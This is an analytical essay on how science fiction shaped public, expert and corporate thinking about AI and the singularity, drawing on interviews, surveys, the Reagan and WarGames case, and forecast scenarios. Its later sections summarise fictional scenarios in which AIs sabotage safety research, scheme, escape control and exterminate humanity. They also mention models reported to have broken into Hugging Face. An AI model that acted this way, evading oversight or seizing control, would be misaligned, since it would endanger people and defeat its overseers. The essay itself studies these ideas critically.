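Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. Some had picked up the plots from jokes, conversations and the internet. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for every survey that compares viewers with non-viewers, because the two groups can look alike even if the stories have influenced both.

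Most students did not expect the films' plots to come true, and pointed out that films need conflict to attract an audience. But only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Students usually thought that films exaggerate a real problem. Most thought a milder version of the problem could happen, and that a moderately good future with helpful machines was more likely than a disaster. A few found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI.

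The later group relied less on films. Many of these students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. Some thought the films might not be so far-fetched if a chatbot could already speak so fluently, while others felt that using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were. Few of the later students assumed, as the earlier ones often had, that machines couldn't be truly creative.

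### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" to mean that people consistently find bad futures with AI easier to imagine and describe than good ones. They trace the gap to the wide circulation of dystopian stories. Science fiction supplies what they call narrative templates, familiar plots that people can borrow when they describe the future. For example, a student can mention *The Terminator* to evoke a villain, a war and a ruined city, but has no equally famous film to cite about AI reducing poverty.

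The interviews are good evidence that the gap exists among these students, but weaker evidence that films caused it. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment whatever people watch. One student made a similar point, saying that a future in which everybody is happy has less potential for a story. Researchers could test this by asking about a technology that has few famous films, such as new methods of farming. If people described bad futures for that technology just as easily, films about AI could not be the main reason for the gap.

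The question's wording may also have encouraged students to answer with film plots. They had to imagine a very negative future involving robots as well as AI, and most well-known stories on that subject are science fiction. A question about AI in hospitals or courts might have brought more real examples to mind.

The researchers interviewed a small, unusual sample of young, educated people in one capital city, and deliberately left out anyone with technical training. Older people may have seen fewer dystopian films and may feel more anxious about technology. The students referred almost entirely to Western films and series, so the results might apply elsewhere in Europe, but 60 volunteers can't show how common the gap is in any country. The researchers also didn't interview the same students twice, so the differences between the two groups could partly reflect who took part, although ChatGPT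 is the obvious explanation for most of them.

Vicsek and Pinter worry about the gap because people can't easily work towards a future they can't describe. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. This might help people describe good futures in more detail, but the interviews didn't test it.

The bad futures the students described usually involved a complete break with the present, such as a war or the collapse of civilization, while the good ones were small improvements to their current lives. The students may therefore have learned to associate sudden, total change, as in a hard singularity, with disaster, and gradual change, as in a soft one, with convenience. That would leave out fast transitions that go well and slow ones that go badly. Fiction does offer a model of gradual decline, though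 few of these students used it. One described robots doing everything for people who sit at home all day, as in the animated film *WALL-E*.

### Fiction as shorthand

Media researcher Jenny Kitzinger had reached a similar conclusion about biotechnology years earlier. According to Vicsek and Pinter, her British research found that most people did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen. In a 2008 study of focus groups on new technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger found that people used fiction mostly as shorthand to illustrate a point, and seldom as a source of facts. Someone might mention *Frankenstein* to say that scientists should be careful, without believing that anyone would build a monster.

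The Budapest interviews support this account of what people believe, since most students called the films exaggerated. But they also suggest that a story can limit what people are able to imagine even when nobody believes it. People have a shorthand only for ideas that already have a famous example. If someone can express the danger of AI in two words but needs ten minutes to describe a benefit, the danger will come up more often in conversation.

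Kitzinger's research is a good reason to reject the idea that audiences simply believe what they see. But it can't rule out influences that people don't admit or notice, such as the one in the quiz experiments, where readers carried over false statements from stories.

### How fast the public thinks AI will advance

Few surveys ask the public about the speed of AI, and their results don't agree. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which the American public put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years at 54%. The term meant machines that could do almost every economically important task better than a typical person.

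In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported expectations of much slower progress. The public expected that by 2037 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. Experts expected this by 2030, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, expected it by 2028. Outperforming a typical person at nearly every job is a larger achievement, yet the public in the earlier report expected AI to do that several years before 2037.

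The difference between the two surveys probably has more to do with their wording than with a change in opinion. The public might have become more cautious, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AI improved very quickly in those years. People asked for a percentage chance within ten years are likely to guess near the middle, so the 54% may partly reflect uncertainty. People asked about eight-hour tasks have something definite to picture, although most have never seen an AI attempt one. Both dates are therefore rough guides to what people expect.

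The institute's results still count against the claim that *The Terminator* and its imitators led the public to expect powerful AI too soon, because the public's date is seven years later than the experts'. The people who expect the fastest progress are those who have studied AI or are good at forecasting. Even so, films could have had some effect, since the public might have said 2045 without them.

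Predicted dates don't test the claim that films taught people to expect sudden change. As with the engineering students' answers about 2030, a date doesn't show how long someone expects the transition to take. A superforecaster who answers 2028 could expect a softer takeoff than a person who answers 2037.

Many people may have no particular timetable in mind, judging by answers to the British survey. Cave and colleagues asked respondents whether each prediction would affect them personally during their lifetime. For computers becoming more powerful than people, 20% of those aged 16 to 34 said yes, as did 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 21% of those aged 55 or over. If respondents had been thinking of a date such as 2070, far more of the youngest group should have said yes. Those who said yes either all expected it quite soon or were expressing a general feeling about AI rather than estimating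 a date.

Films may make the most dramatic changes seem further away. The Budapest students usually placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years ahead, which let them accept that the films contained some truth without worrying about it now. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like film plots. Someone who associates AI takeover with *The Terminator* could expect it to happen suddenly, but not this century, and so see no reason to prepare.

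## How the idea passed from fiction to experts, companies and governments

Surveys of ordinary viewers can miss fiction's influence on the few people who run AI companies or advise governments, any one of whom might matter more than thousands of filmgoers. The heads of leading AI companies now use the word "singularity" in public, but an executive's forecast can resemble a novel without being influenced by it. Better evidence comes from people who named a story as an influence and then acted on it, as President Reagan did in 1983.

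### A film, a question and a directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts World War III, thinking he is playing a game. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games, The Film That Inspired Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, which links to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting. The defence experts in the room tried not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine.

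According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." Government agencies exchanged memos and carried out studies, and 15 months after his question Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

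New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The evidence is good because it includes the date Reagan watched the film, his question about it and an official action on the same subject. But New America and The War Zone both rely on Kaplan for what Reagan and Vessey said, so they don't confirm his account independently.

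The film's role was also limited, because it led Reagan to ask a question but Vessey had to find the answer elsewhere. The computer in *WarGames* tries to launch real missiles by itself, but Reagan's question led to a policy on protecting computers from intruders, not on controlling intelligent machines.

### From a NASA symposium to a mailing list

Vinge presented his 1993 essay to scientists and engineers at a symposium. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), place the event in Westlake, Ohio. A catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), lists Vinge as one of four keynote speakers, along with Moravec, and describes the symposium's subject as the science and technology needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years.

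A science fiction writer was a reasonable choice of speaker for that subject. NASA's researchers were willing to listen to Vinge, but the invitation is not evidence that the agency accepted his forecast or changed any plans because of it. That winter, the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version of the essay. Vinge predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, and that the event might still come as a great surprise.

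The evidence that Vinge influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky is stronger. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, sent to the Extropian mailing list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47, he read a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity" beyond human understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

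Yudkowsky published an essay on the singularity a few months after reading the book, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. As with Reagan, the evidence is a named work, a personal statement about its effect, and later action on the same subject. Yudkowsky wrote his account from memory, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

The sentence that persuaded Yudkowsky reads like Vinge's commentary on his own work rather than part of a story. Science fiction and fantasy had given Yudkowsky different dreams, such as uploading his mind and walking through his favourite fictional worlds, and he credited Vinge with replacing them. Fiction may explain why he picked up the book, but an argument seems to have changed his plans.

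He also called superhuman minds "Powers", as Vinge did in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He probably took the word from the novel, but the message doesn't give a source. Nine days later, Hanson forwarded Vinge's ranking of possible singularities to the same list, so Vinge and one of his most committed readers were by then in the same discussion.

### The Singularity Institute and its summits

From 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, that brought the idea to investors, scientists and journalists. The institute announced the first summit jointly with a Stanford University programme in symbolic systems, which gave the subject some academic standing. Yudkowsky circulated the press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006).

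Vinge spoke with the television journalist Bob Pisani at the 2008 summit, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. More than 800 people attended the 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes (2009) reported that the investor Peter Thiel, one of the speakers, had given the institute more than $100,000.

Not all the speakers believed that a singularity was coming. *Singularity Summit*, an archive kept by the institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Intel's chief technology officer and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil. Speaking at the conference therefore doesn't show that someone accepted Vinge's forecast or had read it. In December 2012, Singularity University (2012), an educational organization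 in California, announced that it had acquired the conference, while the institute moved towards research.

The summits may have helped DeepMind find an investor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company in 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and secured his support there. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, instead reports that Hassabis talked to Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and talked about chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis and Thiel met at the conference before the party.

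In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind founder and helping connect the company with Thiel. She also argues that the relationships among Thiel, Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, significantly shaped that company.

Personal contacts therefore connect Vinge's book to two of the most important AI companies, but the evidence for fiction's influence is weaker for the later contacts. Yudkowsky said that Vinge had set the direction of his life. Thiel's investment shows that he wanted to support DeepMind, perhaps partly because he had enjoyed a conversation about chess, but not that he or the founders got their aims from a novel. The founders might also have found another investor without him.

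The economics blog Noahpinion claims in *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that Vinge's extrapolations are the basis of nearly all present thinking about the singularity. His essays anticipate many current arguments. But AI engineers could have learned the same ideas from Good, Kurzweil or one another, so the overlap alone doesn't show how many engineers Vinge influenced.

### Company leaders adopt the word

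By 2025, company leaders were using Vinge's vocabulary to describe the present. That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

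Altman expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with people quickly taking each new ability for granted. He thought life in the 2030s might not be very different in the ways that mattered most. Yet he also imagined that people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next. That would be extremely fast by any historical standard, so "gentle" seems to describe how he expected the change to feel more than how long it would take.

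*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported a heated debate on social media about Altman's essay. One of Altman's arguments is that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true at every point on an exponential curve, so someone in 1975 could have made the same observation. The argument therefore doesn't support his claim that the takeoff had begun.

Vinge had also called one possible takeoff "gentle" in his 1998 message, almost 27 years before Altman's essay. Altman doesn't credit Vinge with the word, and it is a natural one for a slow transition, so the similarity doesn't show that Altman took it from Vinge.

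On a podcast released in July 2026, Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch without taking it very seriously.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, also wrote that the singularity had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects Musk's post with news of the Hugging Face incident, while International Business Times' *What Is the Singularity* dates a similar declaration to January. He may have said it more than once. In May, Hassabis had put humanity only at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

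On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He quoted Vinge's 1993 essay and said that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Vinge's idea had reached people who help to run the world economy, but it was too early for any of them to have acted on it.

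Clark's quotation shows that he knew Vinge's work, but not that it inspired his own. In the same lecture, he traced his interest in AI to his early career as a journalist, when he reported on data centres and became obsessed with the subject. He left journalism for OpenAI in 2016.

### What exactly has begun

Whether these claims are true depends on what the speakers mean by "singularity". Clark defined it as a period in which AI greatly speeds up science and technology, making it hard for people to keep up. Although Clark quoted Vinge, this definition is closer to the conversation Ulam recalled than to Vinge's own, which requires a greater-than-human mind.

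As evidence of what AI can already contribute, Clark cited proposed solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But more code does not necessarily mean faster progress, and Clark presented the general acceleration of science as a prediction for the coming years.

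Altman and Clark are probably right if "singularity" is used in its weakest sense, that technology speeds up further technological change. But that has been true for a very long time, so it gives no reason to date the singularity to 2025 or 2026. Their claims are premature under Vinge's definition. AI systems surpass people at some tasks, but people still lead most of the research, even at Anthropic.

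Good's intelligence explosion also does not seem to have begun, since Cunningham and colleagues found the present feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Altman conceded as much for 2025 by using the word "larval". He gave no new definition in the remarks that news organizations quoted in 2026, so it is hard to say what had changed his mind beyond the rapid progress of the year between.

A soft takeoff is harder to identify, because by Vinge's definition people may disagree about when it starts. Historians might one day agree that it began in 2026, even though nobody could have proved it at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez warns that this way of thinking could lead people to treat every new AI ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Clark's claim can at least be tested, since it will be wrong if AI keeps improving for several years and science as a whole doesn't speed up.

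### Jensen Huang and other sceptics

Some sceptics set a higher standard than any of the definitions above. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This is a good reason not to treat the break-in as an awakening. But an intelligence explosion could happen among machines that pursue goals set by humans, so Jackson's test could miss one.

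The other sceptics in The Week's survey of opinion give different reasons for their doubts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says current systems can't keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also thinks people may cross into the singularity without noticing. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do.

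The scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the chief executives has defined the singularity. This applies well to Altman and Musk, but less well to Clark, who gave a definition. Marcus also argues that people could still switch AI off, and points to employers who claim to replace staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. He predicts that no singularity will happen this decade, which is a stronger claim than his evidence about the present can support.

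Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, thechipmaker that supplies most AI companies, is the most prominent sceptic in business. He has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". In September 2026, CBS News reported an interview in which he called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) quotes him putting the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and questioning the motives of other AI leaders.

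In March 2026, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Fridman had defined it as AI able to build a technology company worth over a billion dollars, according to *We've achieved AGI* (Jacobs, 2026). Huang added that the company would not have to last, and that 100,000 AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia. He can consistently believe that AI has passed this threshold and still reject a singularity, because a machine that could found a short-lived company may not be able to design a better machine.

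In an earlier interview, Huang complained that respected people had done damage with a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the AI 'doomer narrative'* reports his concern that such stories discourage investment that would make AI safer, although he also said that the pessimists made many sensible points. His warning may be right, but his company profits from that investment. That is a reason to check his estimate of zero, just as Altman's interests are a reason to check Altman's claims. Calling the idea science fiction doesn't prove that disaster is impossible, which a probability of exactly zero would require.

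Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that an approaching economic explosion should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people who expected to be much richer soon would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. According to Roytburg, the market did not react to Huang's declaration. This is evidence about what investors expect, but they could be wrong, and a singularity at first confined to a few laboratories might not affect their expectations until later.

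### Is the singularity a faith?

Huang's phrase "science fiction narrative" repeats an older criticism. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The philosopher John Gray has compared the singularity to apocalyptic myths in which one event interrupts history and transforms the world, and Stross came to hold a similar view.

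The journalist Erik Sofge made the case at length in *The End Is A.I.*, published in Popular Science in 2014. He compared Vinge's citation of Bear's story to a prophet quoting scripture. He also wrote that science fiction writers tend to "leave the room" when a machine becomes intelligent. Vinge's "True Names" takes a few paragraphs near the end to explain that the hostile AI grew from a fragment of an abandoned government security program. In the first *Terminator* film, Skynet simply "got smart". Sofge concluded that believers in the singularity make the same leap, which he called faith.

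Sofge supported this with a list of failed forecasts by AI researchers. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. These failures are good reasons to distrust predicted dates for the singularity, but weaker evidence against it ever happening, since the chess prediction did eventually come true. Sofge also doesn't show that either man got his forecast from fiction.

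George Dvorsky, who writes about the future, replied to Sofge in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with Ramez Naam, whom Sofge had quoted in support. Dvorsky objected that Sofge underrated speculative fiction as a way to anticipate the future. He also argued that the danger doesn't depend on a conscious machine or a copy of the human brain, because large numbers of specialized programs could escape human control if they were fast and capable enough.

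Naam answered that "singularity" suggests a jump to infinity, which nobody expects, and that people had started using it as an answer to every problem, from illness to climate change. Dvorsky largely agreed about the word and said it was time to retire it. He preferred terms such as "machine intelligence explosion", because they describe what might happen instead of what people can't foresee. By then the two were arguing about technology rather than faith, and they still disagreed about how likely such machines were to get out of control.

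An idea's origin in fiction doesn't settle whether it is true. Reagan got his worry about computer security from a Hollywood film, and Vessey confirmed it by looking into real computers. Coming from a science fiction novel is no reason to dismiss MacLeod's phrase either. The singularity's roots are only partly fictional, since Good presented the intelligence explosion in an essay.

The charge is more convincing where a story replaces evidence, as when Vinge cited only "Blood Music" to support a hard takeoff. Critics can dispute estimates like those of Chan and colleagues without discussing religion, so the charge is weaker there.

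Yudkowsky's 1998 message supports the charge better than anything Sofge cites. He looked forward to a "Final Dawn" and wrote that his dedication to the singularity would barely change if the chance of survival and similar probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. A commitment that depends so little on probabilities is much like faith. But he said this left him free to weigh the evidence calmly, and he had already given up his comforting certainty that superhuman minds would spare humanity. His original belief may have resembled a religious one, but he later moved from trying to hasten the singularity to warning against it.

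Sofge's other main argument was that AI was not becoming more general. He quoted Naam's remark that engineers were only building better specialized systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing Watson, which couldn't play chess. This argument was reasonable in 2014 but is much weaker now, because much of the progress in mathematics, programming and biology that Clark described came from the same underlying technology.

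### Stories made to order

Researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously have complained about science fiction too. Emilia Javorsky directs a programme on the future at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first discussed AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." She objects that this image suggests the wrong danger, because real AI systems are not malevolent.

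Huang and Javorsky both think science fiction distorts the debate about AI. Huang dismisses warnings of catastrophe by comparing them to science fiction, while Javorsky wants readers to take the warnings seriously without imagining an evil robot. Her remark is based on recollection rather than a count of articles.

The institute has responded by paying for different stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams from several disciplines to imagine futures with friendly AI. Entries have included a central AI that distributes goods fairly and digital nations without borders. The institute also joined Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises television writers, to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for scripts that show fair uses of AI. The winning script of the first contest, held in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until the first murder in a generation shakes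 the residents' confidence.

Like Reagan's directive, these projects have a documented link to a film, since Javorsky describes their purpose partly as steering people away from the Terminator. Their results are much less clear. The imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found suggests a need for the projects, but a script can affect the public only if someone films it and people watch it. The article reports prizes, but not audiences or changes in opinion.

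A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in the same article, found that people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative tended to treat it with hostility, and the chatbot then responded with hostility too. Stories that made people less suspicious might therefore improve how some chatbots behave, although the study did not look specifically at expectations that came from films.

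Hopeful stories could also mislead if powerful readers treat them as plans, a habit Stross complained about. A writer can simply describe an AI as fair, but engineers would have to work out how to build one. The contests reward good outcomes, so a writer could win by depicting a happy town without explaining how its people kept control as AI overtook them, or whether they had a weekend or thirty years to do it.

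## Forecasts written as stories

Some forecasters now write scenario stories about AI, which borrow their form from fiction but give dates that readers can later check against events. To date the events, the writer has to decide whether people have a weekend or thirty years to keep control. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, put online in April 2025. It is set mainly at OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI advances from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to a superintelligence at the end of 2027.

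### How the group wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from launch week, reports that he left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new work as the promised sequel. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the group's material in livelier prose. The other co-authors are Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, Thomas Larsen, who once did safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

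AI 2027 is a scenario whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It was written one period at a time, starting with the first few months and continuing to an ending. The whole draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Vinge and Williams adjusted the timing of their takeoffs to suit the plot. Kokotajlo's group estimated how long each step beyond a superhuman programmer would take human researchers, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. For example, a step that needs four years of human work would take just under five months if AI made the work ten times as fast. The estimates still rely on judgement, but a critic can dispute each one separately.

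### Nine months in 2027

The decisive part of the scenario has four milestones:

| Milestone | Date in the story | Time since the last one |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but is faster and cheaper | March 2027 | – |
| AI does the same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | 5 months |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 3 months |
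| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 1 month |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. By September, a better system called Agent-4 has raised that speedup to about fifty times, so OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week.

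The plot depends on a race between OpenBrain and a Chinese company. Chinese spies steal an earlier OpenBrain system in February, and by autumn the Chinese company is only two months behind. Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research meant to keep AI under control. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

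In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US government officials. It later agrees with its Chinese counterpart that a single new AI will replace them both, supposedly to keep the peace. In mid-2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Its motive is much closer to the indifference Eden describes than to Skynet's malice.

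In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A committee of company and government members ends up controlling a superintelligence, according to Faster, Please!'s *Superintelligence soon*. The authors wrote this ending second, as a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, and warn that it is not a recommendation.

### A fast mind in a slower world

By Vinge's definitions, the scenario is nearer to a hard singularity than a soft one. Superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, a gap far longer than Vinge's hundred hours but closer to his looser limit of a few months. That leaves little time for human planning, and the government sets up its committee in October, two months before superintelligence.

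However, the authors thought the improvement they spread over 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Five years would be a soft takeoff. A reader who remembers only the story will miss that the range included both hard and soft takeoffs.

The consequences take longer, and humanity survives for two and a half years after superintelligence arrives. For most of that time life seems to improve, as diseases disappear and people who lose their jobs receive generous incomes. But in the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. As in *Accelerando*, most people see no reason to object until it is too late.

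People in the story get plenty of warning that AI is advancing, including job losses and a protest in Washington, but they don't hear of Agent-4 until the leak. Before that, most politicians and journalists underestimate the pace, partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction to them. The authors evidently believed that familiar stories could make people less prepared, as some of the Budapest interviews suggest.

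Kokotajlo's group also ran into Vinge's wall. They compare forecasting a superhuman machine's plans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and continue only because a story that stopped there would lose much of its value. They avoid having to invent a superhuman argument by having Agent-4's successor win through ordinary lobbying and office politics. They argue that the plot would still make sense if the successor were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist.

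The discovery of Agent-4's scheming may be in the plot partly for the sake of the story. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI scheming as Agent-4 does. Without the discovery, there would be no leak and no vote, and the story couldn't split into its two endings. The authors don't say they chose it for this reason.

### Readers in government

The scenario reached some powerful people. Axios' *First look* (2026) states that US Vice President JD Vance read it, though the article doesn't quote him or link his reading to any decision. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it but cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Compared with the case of Reagan and *WarGames*, this is good evidence that the scenario drew attention, but not yet that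 it influenced policy.

The group tried to turn attention into policy with a sequel in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Unlike the first story, the sequel is a proposal rather than a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in introducing it. Readers could easily confuse the two, since they look alike and share most of their authors.

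### How the forecast has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their forecast with what happened. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At a 50% pace, everything would take twice as long as in the story.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion around four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

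At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the forecasters had placed in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The correction makes the takeoff softer as well as later.

They have since become less pessimistic about their own accuracy. A note in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%, and an August update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. This milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder, and is met when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The authors count one clear miss for mid-2026, the story's prediction that the Chinese government would pool the country's AI research and direct most new chips to it. Their largest measured error was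 in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

The authors assigned these grades themselves, although they publish the figures behind them. The overall result also depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave about 58–66%, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. Individual grades can also change quickly. The authors first graded OpenAI's valuation at 44% of the predicted pace, and a few months later the team commented on the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend. An outside assessment on LessWrong, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, was less favourable.

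A bigger problem is that the grades so far cover the less controversial part of the story. For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends, and it describes this part as much better grounded than what follows. Good grades for those years support the trends, but they can't show that a superhuman coder would lead to superintelligence in nine months, which depends on how strong the feedback loop in AI research becomes. Measuring the pace of events against the story also assumes that they are following the same route, only faster or slower. In the story, Agent-4 stays quietly in its data centre because an escape would attract attention, whereas the real agents that broke into Hugging Face were much weaker.

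The title "AI 2027" caused a misunderstanding about when its authors expected human-level AI. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that they didn't know when it would arrive. When they published, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. If 2027 had a probability of 20% and every other year had less, it would be the right year to choose for a story, even though there would be an 80% chance that the forecast was wrong.

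### Extinction, drift and a stock market memo

Scenario stories differ in what they are meant to predict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control while it is still too weak to win openly. It spreads copies of itself, manipulates people and releases a virus that causes cancer, and humanity eventually dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the ending, but they don't expect events to follow this course and decline to forecast a date. The story's accuracy is therefore almost impossible to check before it is too late to prevent that ending.

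Paul Christiano described a slower loss of control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In its first half, people use AI to pursue goals they can measure, such as reducing reported crime, which may not make anyone safer. Most systems do roughly what people asked, but society gradually loses the ability to direct its own future. Christiano gives no dates, villain or decisive vote, and it would be hard to add them without changing the argument. Scenario stories told in dated entries may therefore favour sudden change, because each entry needs an event. Someone who learned about AI mainly from such stories could come to expect a sudden, visible change simply because of the format.

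"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" uses economic statistics to date a gradual decline. James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published it in February 2026 as a fictional financial memo from June 2028. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, which is quoted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*. In the story, AI damages the economy by fulfilling its promise. According to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 38% from its 2026 peak.

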